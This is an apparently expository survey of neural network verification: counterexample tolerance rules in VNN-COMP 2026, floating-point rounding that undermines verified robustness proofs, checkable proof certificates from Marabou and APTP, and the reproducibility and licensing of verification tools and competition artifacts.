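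A network can also amplify the effect of an input tolerance. In this example, the tolerance changes y by at most 0.000002. If the network multiplied the difference by 1,000, the same tolerance could change y by 0.002. The organizers therefore cannot choose one tolerance that is equally harmless for every benchmark.

Zero tolerance also causes problems, because many counterexamples lie on the edge of the permitted range, and rounding can push them outside it. Suppose an input's upper limit is 0.1. The nearest 32-bit floating-point number is about 0.1000000015, slightly above the limit, so an exact check will reject it. A verifier that works with 32-bit numbers would have to submit the next lower number instead.

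### The 2026 rule

Ladner and colleagues explain that for 2026 the organizers allow a small tolerance in a counterexample's output, but its input must now satisfy its limits exactly. The organizers run the input in their reference environment, with ONNX Runtime fixed at version 1.26.0, and compare the output with the original property. If the output violates the property exactly, the counterexample is "correct". If it misses by no more than 0.0001, the counterexample is "correct with tolerance". In that case, the tool still receives the full 10 points, but the organizers do not use the counterexample to penalize tools that answered unsat.

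For the query "y > 1", the rules give these results:

| Submitted input | Output y | Small tolerance, 2025 | Rule of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1.0000005, 0) | 1.0000005 | Valid | Incorrect |
| (1, 0) | 1 | Valid | Correct with tolerance |
| (0.99995, 0) | 0.99995 | Invalid | Correct with tolerance |
| (0.5, 0) | 0.5 | Invalid | Incorrect |

Under the new rule, a near miss cannot turn a verifier's correct proof into an error. However, a tool that answers sat and submits (1, 0) earns as many points as one that proves the property, even though the query has no solution. The output tolerance is 100 times larger than in 2025, and it is absolute, so its effect depends on the scale of the network's outputs. If a network's scores typically differed by only 0.0001, almost any input would pass.

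Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise. They acknowledge that the reference output is rounded and may differ from the real-valued output that many verifiers reason about. A counterexample very close to the limit may still be classified differently depending on the details of the run. Standardizing the software makes the competition's decisions repeatable, but validity still depends on the implementation. The processor can also vary, because the organizers check each counterexample on the type of machine that the tool's team chose.

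Verifiers could avoid most borderline cases by submitting counterexamples that break the limit by a wider margin. For the false claim that y is at most 0.9, the input (1, 0) exceeds the limit by 0.1, which is too much for ordinary rounding error to hide. The input (0.9000001, 0) is also a counterexample, but rounding error could hide the violation. Kaulen and colleagues suggest research into counterexamples that remain valid on different hardware. Until tools produce them routinely, their developers could at least report by how much an output breaks the limit.

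### Verified properties that failed in execution

*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) provides the strongest early evidence that proofs can fail in this way. Jia and Rinard trained one network on MNIST and one on CIFAR-10, and used MIPVerify, a complete verifier, to prove robustness around individual images. They then looked for inputs inside the verified range that the real program misclassified.

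Such inputs are most likely where a proof only just succeeds. Jia and Rinard therefore darkened each image until MIPVerify could barely prove it robust, and searched near the point where the network's decision was closest. They tested 32 images from each collection with five PyTorch implementations of convolution, two for CPUs and three for GPUs. In 82 of the 320 cases, they found an input that contradicted the proof.

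| Implementation | MNIST, of 32 | CIFAR-10, of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Processor, matrix multiplication | 2 | 16 |
| Processor, default | 3 | 12 |
| Graphics card, matrix multiplication | 1 | 7 |
| Graphics card, implicit matrix multiplication | 3 | 6 |
| Graphics card, Winograd | 7 | 25 |

All the results in each column came from the same network file, so a team that reran the experiment with a different PyTorch setting would have found a different number of failures. The Winograd method produced the most failures, as expected from its larger rounding errors.

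Jia and Rinard chose the brightness of each image to bring it close to the limit. An ordinary photograph will rarely be so close, so the 82 cases do not mean that a quarter of verified images are unsafe. However, *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) describes similar violations for natural test images, without first adjusting them, within the distance that had supposedly been certified as safe. It is also hard to tell how much the network's rounding contributed to Jia and Rinard's result, because MIPVerify depends on the optimizer Gurobi, which makes rounding errors of its own.

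*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) separates these causes. It calls a verifier theoretically sound if its bounds contain the network's exact output, and practically sound if they contain every output the deployed program can produce. A verifier can be theoretically sound without being practically sound. For example, in 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, evaluating 2^53 − 2^53 + 1 from left to right gives 1 without rounding, so a verifier that uses this order can correctly report that the sum is exactly 1. But if the deployed program computes 2^53 + 1 − 2^53, rounding removes the 1 and the result is 0, outside the verifier's bounds.

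To test real verifiers, Szász and colleagues built networks whose behavior depends on the number format or the order of additions. One network classified 98.11% of test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit. Another, run in PyTorch on a graphics card, classified 0.11% correctly when it processed images one at a time and 98.11% when it processed ten together. Each network's file was the same in both runs.

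Szász and colleagues ran eight verifiers in ten configurations, including β-CROWN, on which α,β-CROWN builds. None was practically sound. Every configuration missed the harmful behavior that depended on the number format and failed the hardest test of the order of additions. Some passed easier tests, which the researchers attribute to luck because nothing in the methods guarantees a pass.

These networks were built to deceive, and an honestly trained network is very unlikely to change its answers so drastically. The hardest test is also partly hypothetical, because its harmful behavior did not appear in any of the eight environments that Szász and colleagues tried. Their result matters most to someone who accepts a network from an untrusted supplier because it comes with a proof. For everyone else, it shows that a proof covers a particular kind of arithmetic and may not apply when the same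 file runs in another environment.

### Bounds that allow for rounding

Verifiers can account for their own rounding errors. *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (2024) describes a rounding mode that computes a lower and an upper bound on the exact result of every operation. The final interval is a little too wide, but it always contains the exact value. This mode works only on CPUs, and users can switch it off to save time. In the 2026 competition PyRAT ran on a machine with a graphics card, so some of its proofs from that year may lack this protection.

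Pessimistic rounding makes PyRAT sound for real arithmetic, but not automatically for the deployed network, as the sum with 2^53 shows. Szász and colleagues prove that bounds computed this way are also sound for the deployed program if the program always performs its operations in the same order and the verifier follows that order, with the same precision and rounding rules. But the verifier's developers then need to know every detail of the environment, and the proof no longer applies if a library update changes the order. If the order varies from run to run, the verifier has to find the worst one, which Szász and colleagues suspect is NP-hard.

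Jia and Rinard had already recommended that developers of sound verifiers state which implementations their results apply to. Research on the problem continues, for example in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026).

### Safety margins

A simpler remedy is to prove slightly more than necessary. Suppose rounding changes a network's output by at most δ for any permitted input. If a verifier proves that the exact output is at most 1 − δ, the deployed output is at most 1. For the two-neuron network, δ is tiny because one neuron always outputs zero and rounding changes the other by at most 0.00000003.

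The method is rigorous only if someone has proved the value of δ, and for large networks the provable values are much larger than the errors usually seen in practice. A standard bound from numerical analysis says that a 32-bit sum of n products is wrong by at most about n × 0.00000006 times the sum of the products' absolute values. The bound holds for any order of additions, provided no number is too large or too small for the format. With 3,072 inputs, the size of a small color photograph, the factor is about 0.00018. Later layers can magnify this error and add their own, and methods such as Winograd need a separate analysis. As δ grows, the verifier fails to prove a growing number of true properties.

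Jia and Rinard warn that guessing a safety margin, as people may be tempted to do in practice, guarantees nothing. Their example is verifying a network for changes of up to 0.1 and claiming robustness only up to 0.09999. An unsound verifier's error can be much larger than that gap, especially if an adversary designed the network.

Jia and Rinard's data suggest that margins would still help with ordinary networks. They also ran CROWN, an incomplete verifier whose loose bounds act as an unintended margin, on the MNIST images. It proved robustness for 29 of the 32 original images but for none of the darkened ones, so a CROWN user would have received no proof for any of the images that caused trouble. Jia and Rinard had to construct a special network to mislead CROWN.

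### Removing the ambiguity

Another approach is to change the network so that rounding errors cannot affect the result. If all inputs to a layer are multiples of one fixed number and all weights are multiples of another, the exact output is a multiple of their product. For example, if both numbers are 0.25, the exact output is a multiple of 0.0625. If a computer returns 0.187503, rounding to the nearest multiple restores the exact answer, 0.1875. This works for any order of additions, as long as the error is less than half that product. Jia and Rinard propose such quantized networks as a way to make the verifier's results match the program's completely. However, the weights are coarser, and in 2020 researchers knew much less about training and verifying robust networks of this kind.

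Exact solvers, which calculate with fractions, would eliminate the verifier's rounding errors but are probably too slow for large networks. Their results would also apply only to a network that runs in exact arithmetic, and Jia and Rinard knew of no deep learning library that offered it.

Engineers can instead verify the program that will run. The C code for SoftSign specifies the number type and the order of operations, so a software verifier can find the drop at 15. But software verifiers scale poorly. On Manino and colleagues' benchmark, they gave the right verdict for only 11% of the programs on average. In earlier work that Manino and colleagues cite, software verifiers could not prove two matrix multiplication algorithms equivalent for tables larger than 10 × 10 × 10.

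Even C code may give slightly different results on different systems, because functions such as tanh come from a mathematical library that varies between them. The functions in the CORE-MATH library always return the correctly rounded result, using algorithms that researchers have formally verified. It has no square root, though, and some of its functions use 128-bit numbers, which most software verifiers don't support.

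The remaining option is to control how the network runs. *TAO* (2025), which presents a protocol for checking that someone else has run a network correctly, describes libraries that always perform operations in the same way and training systems that log their rounding decisions. These allow exact replay on different graphics cards, but they slow down computation and take engineering work. TAO's own protocol instead accepts small differences, with a separate tolerance for each operator. That is enough to catch a supplier who ran the wrong network, but a safety property with a strict limit would still need a proof that covers the whole tolerance. The paper also mentions FPRev, a tool that works out the order in which existing software and hardware add numbers. FPRev could provide part of the information that Szász and colleagues say a verifier needs.

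## Proofs that a separate program can check

Rerunning a verifier repeats any bugs in its code, even on different hardware. If the verifier also supplies a proof certificate, anyone who doubts an unsat answer needs to trust only the program that checks the certificate. According to Cordeiro and colleagues, a separate checker is useful because its code can be small enough to prove correct, whereas verifiers are usually too complex and too heavily optimized for that.

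### A certificate for the two-neuron network

The query asks for inputs x1 and x2 between 0 and 1 that give y > 1, where y = ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2 − x1). The certificate splits on the sign of x1 − x2. If x1 − x2 ≥ 0, then y = x1 − x2, and a violation would have to satisfy three inequalities at once:

x1 ≤ 1
−x2 ≤ 0
x2 − x1 < −1

The last line is x1 − x2 > 1 with the signs reversed. Adding the three lines cancels both variables and leaves 0 < 0, which is false, so this case contains no violation. If x1 − x2 < 0, the same argument works with x1 and x2 swapped.

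The certificate needs to store only the split and, for each case, the multipliers (1, 1, 1). The checker adds the inequalities and confirms that the two cases cover every input, without searching. If a bug made the verifier answer unsat for "y > 0.9", the last line would be x2 − x1 < −0.9 and the sum would be 0 < 0.1. That is true, so the checker would reject the certificate. No other multipliers would produce a contradiction, because the input (1, 0) satisfies all three inequalities.

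Farkas' lemma, a theorem about linear inequalities, guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever a linear system has no solution. The inequalities a₁·x ≤ b₁, …, aₘ·x ≤ bₘ have no common solution exactly when there are numbers λ₁, …, λₘ, none of them negative, such that

λ₁a₁ + … + λₘaₘ = 0 and λ₁b₁ + … + λₘbₘ < 0.

The weighted sum then reduces to the false inequality that zero is at most a negative number. (If a strict inequality has a positive multiplier, as in the example, a total of exactly zero is also enough.) *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) proves that the checking time grows only linearly with the number of nonzero coefficients and the length of the fractions.

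The lemma applies only to linear systems, so a full certificate for a ReLU network is a tree of cases with a set of multipliers at each leaf.

### Proof production in Marabou

In *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022) extended the verifier Marabou to produce certificates. They knew of no earlier neural network verifier that could do this.

Marabou describes the linear part of a problem as equations, with a lower and an upper bound for each variable. For the case x1 − x2 ≥ 0 and the query y ≥ 1.1, the equations include

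x1 − x2 − b1 = 0
b1 − h1 = 0
h1 + h2 − y = 0

where b1 is the first neuron's input. The vector (1, 1, 1) tells the checker to add them up, which gives x1 − x2 + h2 − y = 0. But the bounds allow the left side to be at most 1 − 0 + 0 − 1.1 = −0.1, so it can never be zero.

This form of the proof still works when the vectors are slightly inaccurate. With (1, 1, 0.999) the terms no longer cancel exactly, but the maximum is still negative, at about −0.099, so the proof is valid. A verifier can therefore search with rounded numbers, and an exact checker will accept the result if the margin is large enough.

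The bound h2 ≤ 0 needs its own justification because h2 is the output of a ReLU. In this case x2 − x1 is at most 0, so the second neuron outputs 0, and the certificate stores this bound as a lemma. The checker has a fixed list of rules that lemmas may use. It also confirms that the root of the tree matches the query, that each split covers every phase of a neuron, and that each leaf leads to a contradiction.

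Isac, Barrett and colleagues tested 45 ACAS Xu networks with four properties each. Marabou returned unsat for 113 of the 180 queries, with over 1.46 million leaves in total. The checker rejected only 77 leaves, about 0.005%, but they were spread across 16 queries, so 14% of the proofs contained errors. The team passed the 77 leaves to cvc5, a general solver for logical problems, which took under 20 seconds per leaf to show that they were unsat, so Marabou's verdicts were correct.

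Producing the proofs added 5.7% to the running time on average, and checking them was usually much faster than verification. The full slowdown is probably larger, because the team had switched off the parts of Marabou's bound propagation that could not yet record their steps. Preprocessing ran before proof production started, so checking the proof would not reveal a preprocessing error. *Marabou 2.0* (2024) still describes the proof mode as compatible with only some of the tool's features.

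### Shrinking the proofs

Memory was a bigger problem than time. In their 2025 work on proof minimization, Isac and colleagues report that the proof-producing Marabou exhausted 16 GB of memory on 57 of 180 ACAS Xu queries. Marabou stored every lemma it learned, including many it never used to derive a contradiction.

Their method works backwards from each leaf and keeps only the lemmas used to derive the contradiction there. It then looks for lemmas that the proof uses but does not need. If the query in the example were y ≥ 2.5, the sum would be at most −1.5 with the lemma h2 ≤ 0. Without the lemma, h2 could be as large as 1 and the sum as large as −0.5. This is still negative, so Marabou could delete the lemma.

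The table shows averages for the four benchmarks from VNN-COMP. Proof size is the number of vectors, and times are in seconds. All figures are for Marabou with proof production switched on.

| Benchmark | Proof size, original | Proof size, minimized | Verification, original | Verification, minimized | Checking, original | Checking, minimized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 302,021 | 52,890 | 266 | 295 | 66 | 8 |
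| cersyve | 163,592 | 51,284 | 87 | 93 | 14 | 3 |
| CORA (part) | 49,202 | 8,820 | 1,278 | 1,583 | 1,633 | 266 |
| safeNLP | 55,067 | 10,119 | 14.7 | 14.9 | 5.9 | 1.0 |

On the CORA networks, checking the original proofs took longer than finding them. Minimization reversed this, at the price of 24% more verification time.

Deleting unused lemmas without the further minimization raised the number of solved ACAS Xu queries from 123 to 151 and ended the memory failures. The other 29 queries reached the five-hour time limit. The best tools in the 2026 competition needed at most two minutes per ACAS Xu instance, but they had graphics cards and didn't have to produce proofs. Isac and colleagues say they included every competition benchmark on which the proof-producing Marabou scales reasonably well, so it still can't handle most of the competition's tasks.

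### Checking the checker

Marabou's built-in checker is written in C++ and uses floating-point numbers, so it could make some of the same kinds of error as the verifier. In *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification*, Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2024) describe a replacement written in Imandra, which is both a programming language and a theorem prover, so they can prove properties of the checker itself. Exact arithmetic makes such a checker more reliable but slower.

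Another approach is to reuse checkers from other fields. *PICID* (2025) translates Marabou's proofs into Alethe, a format for general logic solvers, which already has a fast independent checker. If Marabou finds that one of its own vectors is invalid, it marks the case for a more numerically stable solver, which may repair the proof or reveal a mistake in the verification. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) proposes solver-independent certificates made of exact fractions and gives worked examples.

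In TorchLean, George and colleagues check certificates inside the proof assistant Lean, against the same definition of the network that they use to run it. A certificate alone doesn't guarantee that its equations match the network file, and using the same definition for both closes this gap. However, George and colleagues do not treat the fast low-level code that executes the network as verified.

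Parts of a verifier can also be proved correct. *Proving Termination and Correctness of the Partitioning Engine* (Davis, Sha and colleagues, 2026) uses the verification language Dafny to prove that the algorithm the verifier VeRAPAk uses to divide up a problem always terminates and is structurally correct. Unlike a certificate, the proof doesn't have to be repeated for every query. But VeRAPAk passes the pieces to interchangeable routines that the proof doesn't cover, and a bug in one of them could still produce a false unsat.

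### Proofs about a simplified network

Some verifiers first replace the network with a smaller one whose possible outputs include all those of the original. If the smaller network cannot violate the property, neither can the original. Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2025), in *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, show how to certify this method with a proof in two parts:

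- The smaller network covers every output of the original.
- The query is unsat for the smaller network.

The design uses Marabou to prove that the query is unsat and the verifier CORA to simplify the network. CORA removes neurons with similar ranges and adds the range of their combined effect to the next layer. In the two-neuron network, it might replace h2 with its range, from 0 to 1. The output would then be h1 plus some number between 0 and 1, so it would be at most 2. This bound rules out y > 2 but not y > 1, so the algorithm would have to restore the neuron for the original query.

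The checker validates the simplification by comparing the remaining weights with the original ones and recalculating the added ranges. This check doesn't depend on how CORA chose the neurons. The search can also start with any fast verifier and produce a proof only once the answer is unsat.

Elboher and colleagues expect smaller networks to give smaller proofs, but they leave implementing the design and measuring its effect for later work. It is therefore unclear how much smaller the proofs would be, especially for properties that hold only narrowly and so need a detailed network.

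### One proof format for several verifiers

Marabou's certificates record the steps of its own method, so other verifiers cannot easily produce them. Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer, in *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs*, presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, instead record only what most branch-and-bound verifiers have in common, the tree of cases. Their format is called APTP, for "activation pattern tree proofs". After declarations and a copy of the query, the proof for the two-neuron network would be:

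```
(assert (or
  (and (>= N_1 0))
  (and (< N_1 0))))
```

N_1 is the first neuron, and each line that begins with "and" is one leaf of the tree. The proof contains no multipliers or weights, and the checker reads the weights from the ONNX file.

The checker, APTPchecker, must therefore do more work. For each leaf, it builds a problem containing the network, the query and the fixed phases, and uses the commercial optimizer Gurobi to determine whether a solution exists. If Gurobi finds every leaf infeasible, the checker certifies the proof. It can also skip leaves by showing that a larger case containing them is infeasible.

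According to *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs*, APTPchecker has about 800 lines of code, compared with 20,000 for α,β-CROWN or NeuralSAT. But the 800 lines don't include the Gurobi solver, which the checker relies on to be correct and both verifiers also use for some problems. The researchers suggest running several solvers to guard against errors in one of them. They argue on paper that the algorithm is correct. They also tested a simplified version of about 100 lines with an automated analysis tool, which confirmed 58 paths through the program before it reached its time limit. This is useful evidence, but weaker than a machine-checked proof of the whole checker.

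The experiments covered 400 true robustness properties on 16 ReLU networks, eight fully connected and eight convolutional. The networks had between 64 and 3,920 neurons and up to 1.7 million parameters. The team left out ACAS Xu, which verifiers can solve without splitting neurons, and residual networks, which the checker did not yet support.

With 1,000 seconds for verification and checking together, NeuralSAT and APTPchecker completed 363 of the 400 problems, while Marabou and its own checker completed 70. Much of the difference may come from the verifiers, because Marabou's checker has nothing to check when Marabou doesn't find a proof. Duong and colleagues compare the checkers more fairly in their slides, using 54 problems that Marabou had solved. The slowest check took 785 seconds with Marabou's checker and 38 with APTPchecker.

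NeuralSAT's proofs averaged 95 leaves and α,β-CROWN's averaged 230, although a few proofs had thousands. APTPchecker certified between 93.7% and 99.4% of the proofs across two configurations of each verifier. The researchers say that recording the tree adds little overhead, but they report one combined time for verification, proof generation and checking.

Marabou's certificates are large, but checking them takes only simple arithmetic. APTP proofs are short because they leave out the reasoning at each leaf, so Gurobi has to redo that reasoning when the proof is checked.

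### Proofs in other competitions

SAT solvers decide whether a true-or-false formula has a solution, and most modern ones can produce checkable proofs. Such a proof is typically a list of new clauses, each of which the checker can derive from earlier ones. The unsatisfiable formula from the SAT ReLU example has four clauses:

*(x1 or x2), (not x1 or not x2), (x1 or not x2), (not x1 or x2)*

The proof needs only one new clause, "x1", before the final contradiction. If x1 were false, *(x1 or x2)* would require x2 to be true and *(x1 or not x2)* would require it to be false. So x1 must be true, but then one of the other two clauses requires x2 to be true and the other requires it to be false.

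The SAT Competition requires proofs for unsat answers in its main track. The usual format is DRAT. *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* describes fast but unverified checkers, such as DRAT-trim, and slower ones that are certified to be correct and read more detailed formats such as LRAT.

In SV-COMP, the competition for software verifiers, tools accompany their answers with witnesses in a shared format. A witness for a violation describes how the program reaches the error. A witness for a correct program contains invariants, which are conditions that always hold at a given point in the code. Separate programs called validators use the witness to check the answer, and a verifier can lose credit for a correct answer if no validator confirms it.

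An invariant is a hint rather than a complete proof, so the validator still has to do some of the verification itself. APTP similarly gives the tree of cases as a hint. Neural network verification could also borrow the two-stage process from SAT solving. A program like APTPchecker could solve each leaf and write down the multipliers, and a small verified checker would then confirm them with exact arithmetic. Leaves that still contain neurons whose phase is not yet fixed would first need further splits.

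VNN-COMP's organizers eventually want to require proofs, but doing so now would exclude many tools and network types. They could start by reporting certified answers in a separate column, with a separate time limit for checking the proofs. That limit might have to be generous, because checking the original CORA proofs took longer than verification.

### Obstacles to certificates in the fastest verifiers

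α,β-CROWN gets much of its speed from computing linear bounds for many branches at once on a graphics card. In principle, those bounds are already proofs. For the two-neuron network, a certificate could consist of the line (t + 1)/2 for each neuron, because the two lines add up to exactly 1. The checker would not have to replay every rounded operation on the graphics card. It could take the slopes of the lines and recalculate the bound exactly, although a proof with a very small margin might then fail.

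The amount of data is a bigger problem. A network with 3,920 neurons and a tree with 10,000 leaves could need about 39 million slopes. Each line is also valid only within a certain range (−1 to 1 in the example), so the certificate must also include a justification for that range. APTP avoids storing this data by making the checker solve the leaves again. Elboher and colleagues note that developers often have to disable optimizations that the proof mechanism doesn't support, which slows the verifier.

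A common format also has to accommodate different kinds of reasoning. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026) groups verifiers by the evidence they construct:

- multipliers that prove a bound for a simplified version of the problem
- a division of the input range into pieces, with a bound for each piece
- a proof that no combination of neuron phases allows a violation
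- a set that contains every output the network can reach

Some tools combine several of these methods, such as the verifier nnenum, which propagates sets through the network and splits the problem into pieces. APTP fits verifiers that split neurons, but a tool that splits input ranges would need a different kind of tree. A proof also needs an exact statement to prove. VNN-LIB 2.0 defines the query exactly, but not the ONNX operators.

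Even a valid certificate usually applies to a network that calculates with real numbers, so it doesn't rule out violations caused by rounding in the deployed program. A certificate could cover rounding errors if each equation included a rounding term with lower and upper bounds. Someone would then have to prove that those bounds hold for the software and hardware that run the network.

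## Whether published tools and experiments can be run again

People can check a proof certificate or repeat a verification run only if the checker or verifier still works. Research software often stops working within a few years because its authors move on to other projects while the libraries it depends on keep changing. Conferences try to counter this by testing the software behind accepted papers. A few teams have measured how much published software still runs.

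### What an artifact badge promises

Authors at CAV, a leading conference on computer-aided verification, first submitted artifacts for evaluation in 2015. *Dear CAV, We Need to Talk About Reproducibility* (2015) opens with the question of how often readers have tried and failed to re-implement a tool from an earlier CAV paper.

CAV's *Artifact Evaluation* describes the procedure for 2026. At least two reviewers install each artifact and run a short "smoke test", without checking any claims yet. Authors then have five days to fix technical problems. In the full review, the reviewers compare the artifact's output with the paper and decide on three badges:

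- Available: the artifact is in a public archive with a permanent identifier (DOI), and its license lets anyone run it.
- Functional: it is documented, consistent with the paper, complete, and it runs.
- Reusable: it is also available, and good enough for others to build on, for example outside the supplied container.

None of these badges means another team has repeated the study. ETAPS has a "Reproduced" badge for that, but warns that the required follow-up study may be too much for a time-limited review. A normal evaluation can't lead to its "Replicated" badge, because the reviewers use the authors' own artifacts. Its "Available" badge doesn't require the artifact to work.

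*Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) objects that the Functional and Reusable badges certify only that code can produce results, not that it produced the numbers in the paper. This objection is somewhat less fair to CAV, whose reviewers compare the output with the paper's claims. But if the full experiments take days or weeks, CAV asks authors for a representative part that runs in about eight hours on a laptop. That would be a tiny part of a study as large as König and colleagues' comparison of eight verifiers.

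A missing badge is hard to interpret because the rules differ between conferences. In 2026, CAV made artifacts optional for every category of paper, and their evaluation doesn't affect acceptance. The SPIN symposium requires them for full tool papers, according to its *Artifact Evaluation*. USENIX requires researchers with accepted security papers to share their artifacts or explain why they can't.

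### Studies that tried to run published artifacts

The most detailed evidence comes from software engineering. For *The State of Open Science in Software Engineering Research*, Muttakin, Mondal and Roy (2026) examined all 1,372 research papers from ten years of ICSE, one of the field's main conferences. Of these, 1,085 linked to an artifact, 941 had a link that still worked, and 796 had an artifact with something to run. The team picked 100 of the 796 at random and spent about 650 hours trying to run them.

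Of the 100 artifacts in the sample, 40 ran completely, 24 ran in part and 36 did not run at all. Of the 40 that ran completely, 14 reproduced the paper's results, 12 gave results that differed at least in part, 2 gave no results, and 12 gave output that the team could not compare with the paper. If the sample is typical, an outsider could fully reproduce about 8% of the 1,372 papers from their artifacts.

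Of the 60 artifacts that failed completely or in part, 55 had problems with the software environment, and 47 of those lacked essential details such as the operating system or the memory required. In one case, the instructions left out a Docker option that gives a program access to the graphics card. The program reported a division by zero, and the team took five hours to find the cause.

Eight of 11 artifacts from 2021 ran completely, but only seven of 22 from 2024 did. The team limited the time it spent on each problem, so the original authors might have got more of the artifacts to work.

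Studies in other fields found similar problems. *SoK* (2026) covers 187 papers on hardware reverse engineering, of which 31 had public artifacts. The researchers reproduced key results for seven of the 18 papers they could test. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* summarizes a study of machine-learning papers at four security conferences. Only 40% of those papers had artifacts, and 44% of the artifacts ran. Introducing artifact evaluation brought no statistically significant improvement. *From Runnable to Verifiable* (2026) found reachable artifacts for 59 of 104 papers on using language models to confirm software vulnerabilities. Two more had disappeared between the first check and the download because their links were temporary, created for anonymous review.

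None of these studies covers neural network verifiers, so their percentages can't be assumed to apply to the field. Common formats and the competition's standard scripts may make verifiers easier to run than the average research program, though the need for commercial solvers and graphics cards may make them harder to run. König and colleagues ran eight published verifiers and met many errors, but they were comparing the tools' performance, not trying to reproduce earlier results.

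### An independent re-run of SV-COMP

The closest case concerns verifiers of ordinary software. In *Reproduction Report for SV-COMP 2023*, Gerhold and Hartmanns (2023) repeated part of that year's competition. The full event had taken 1,114 days of CPU time, so they chose a subset that included categories in which the leading tools had close scores.

The ranking stayed the same in every category Gerhold and Hartmanns checked. Scores changed slightly, mainly because some runs finished just before the time limit one time and just after it the other. One tool's score rose from 2,725 to 2,733 points. It had led the next tool by only 11 points, so they warned the organizers about the fairness of such close rankings. One check failed because the new run of the tool VeriFuzz produced none of the expected reports of programs that never terminate. They suspected a bug in the scripts or a mistake of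 their own.

Gerhold and Hartmanns concluded that SV-COMP 2023 was reproducible, but they had used the organizer's own cluster and needed his help. The public archive contained all the data but no detailed instructions for repeating the competition. The first instructions he sent left out some Python packages, and he had to expand the instructions several times. An outsider without his help could have worked out the procedure from the scripts, but Gerhold and Hartmanns thought this unlikely in practice.

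### Scripts and commits in VNN-COMP

VNN-COMP records what was run better than most papers do. Each team's installation script must run automatically and obtain any licenses the tool needs. The 2026 report by Ladner and colleagues gives an exact commit for 12 of the 13 tools. For the other, α,β-CROWN, the team links to a separate repository for reproducing the competition's results. This protects the competition version from later changes to the main program, but without a commit, readers cannot tell whether someone has edited the repository since the competition.

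A commit identifies a tool's own code but not necessarily the libraries that the installation script downloads. If the script installs the latest version of a library, the same commit can produce a different program a year later. The public code may also be incomplete. Agate has a public repository and a commit, but its developer provides the full source only on request.

The 2026 report lists the same commit for NeuralSAT, beginning with 8c6a493, as the 2025 report by Kaulen and colleagues, while CORA, nnenum, NNV and PyRAT all have new ones. The team may have entered unchanged code, or someone may have forgotten to update the line. An oversight is plausible because the 2026 report contains others. For example, its summary table lists no license for Bright and vibecheck, although both tools' own entries mention Gurobi. But someone did edit NeuralSAT's entry, which cites four more papers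 than the year before. The two reports don't show which explanation is right, so the repeated commit is not evidence that NeuralSAT's development stopped or that its record is wrong. Anyone who wants to repeat its 2026 results should first check that this commit gives the published answers.

Some teams keep the competition versions of their tools in members' personal GitHub accounts. The link for nnenum led to one student's account in 2025 and to another team member's in 2026. If people delete such accounts after leaving a university, the links stop working. An archive such as Zenodo is safer because it keeps a fixed copy under a DOI. veriVITAL (2024), the group behind NNV, stored the tool's 2024 competition version there as a 3.7 GB download.

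### Licenses

Public code may still need software that isn't free. This table combines the summary and the individual entries in the 2026 report:

| Requirement | Tools |
|---|---|
| Gurobi | α,β-CROWN (for some benchmarks), vibecheck, NeuralSAT, Bright |
| Gurobi, optional | ACT, nnenum |
| MATLAB | NNV, CORA |
| Closed-source license | PyRAT |
| No license listed, full source on request | Agate |
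| None | n2v, SobolBox, SuperSimple |

The seven highest-ranked tools all depend on commercial or closed software for at least some tasks. N2v, in eighth place, is the highest-ranked tool that doesn't.

Gurobi gives academics free licenses, so the main obstacle for them is inconvenience. According to DNNV's installation guide, which Ecosyste.ms reproduces, users must activate the license by hand on their own machine. DNNV's ready-made Docker image therefore contains only the verifiers that don't need Gurobi. Companies and independent auditors may have to pay for a license.

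Replacing commercial software with a free substitute can change an experiment's results. veriVITAL's *VNN-COMP & ARCH-COMP* says that NNV tries Gurobi first, then the free solver GLPK, and then MATLAB's own linprog. This lets NNV run without a Gurobi license, but a slower solver may time out before completing a proof that a faster one would finish. Papers should therefore report which solver the program used. CAV suggests similar replacements, such as the free program GNU Octave for MATLAB, but it doesn't award the Functional badge if the results no longer match the paper's trends.

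NNV's developers have written n2v, an open-source successor in Python, to make the tool easier for other researchers to adopt. It uses the open solver HiGHS for linear programs. In 2026, n2v proved far fewer properties than NNV, so it isn't yet a full replacement. Reproducing an older NNV result still requires MATLAB.

PyRAT is free for academic research, but its source is closed. Outsiders can repeat its results but cannot look in the code for the cause of a suspicious one. In this respect, proof certificates would be more useful for a closed verifier than for an open one, because users could check its answers without seeing its code.

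### The competition's evaluation platform

Ladner and colleagues published VNN-COMP's evaluation platform in 2026. People can install it on their own server and run a tool through the same steps as in the competition. These steps run in a Docker container, which packages a program with its libraries so that it can run on other machines.

The organizers' main reason was cost, since they pay Amazon to run more tools on more benchmarks every year. If all 13 tools had entered every benchmark in 2026 and used all the time allowed, the competition would have taken about 1,900 machine-hours, or 80 days on a single machine. The actual total was lower because tools skipped benchmarks and often finished early, but test runs before the deadline also cost money. Teams can now do those tests on their own machines, and the organizers hope the platform will make it easier to stop using Amazon.

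The program that ran the 2022 competition was already public in RWTH Aachen's *VNN-COMP Automation*, but it works by starting and stopping Amazon machines. The new platform lets outsiders with a suitable server repeat an entry without renting those machines. Timeouts and rounding may still differ, because a container doesn't reproduce the hardware.

### ARCH-COMP's repeatability server

ARCH-COMP, a competition for verifying systems that change over time, already runs its tools on its own server. One category covers neural networks that control a physical system, such as a car or a spacecraft. The network repeatedly reads the system's state and chooses an action, which changes the state it reads next. A verifier has to follow this loop for several seconds of simulated time, whereas VNN-COMP's tasks usually involve a network on its own.

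*ARCH-COMP'26 Repeatability Evaluation Report* (Holzinger and Ladner, 2026) describes a server to which developers upload their tool with a Dockerfile, a list of instructions for building its container. The server runs the tool, shows the developers the results and a log, and lets them correct any problems. It then stores the submission and results in a public archive, with a script that repeats the whole evaluation in one step.

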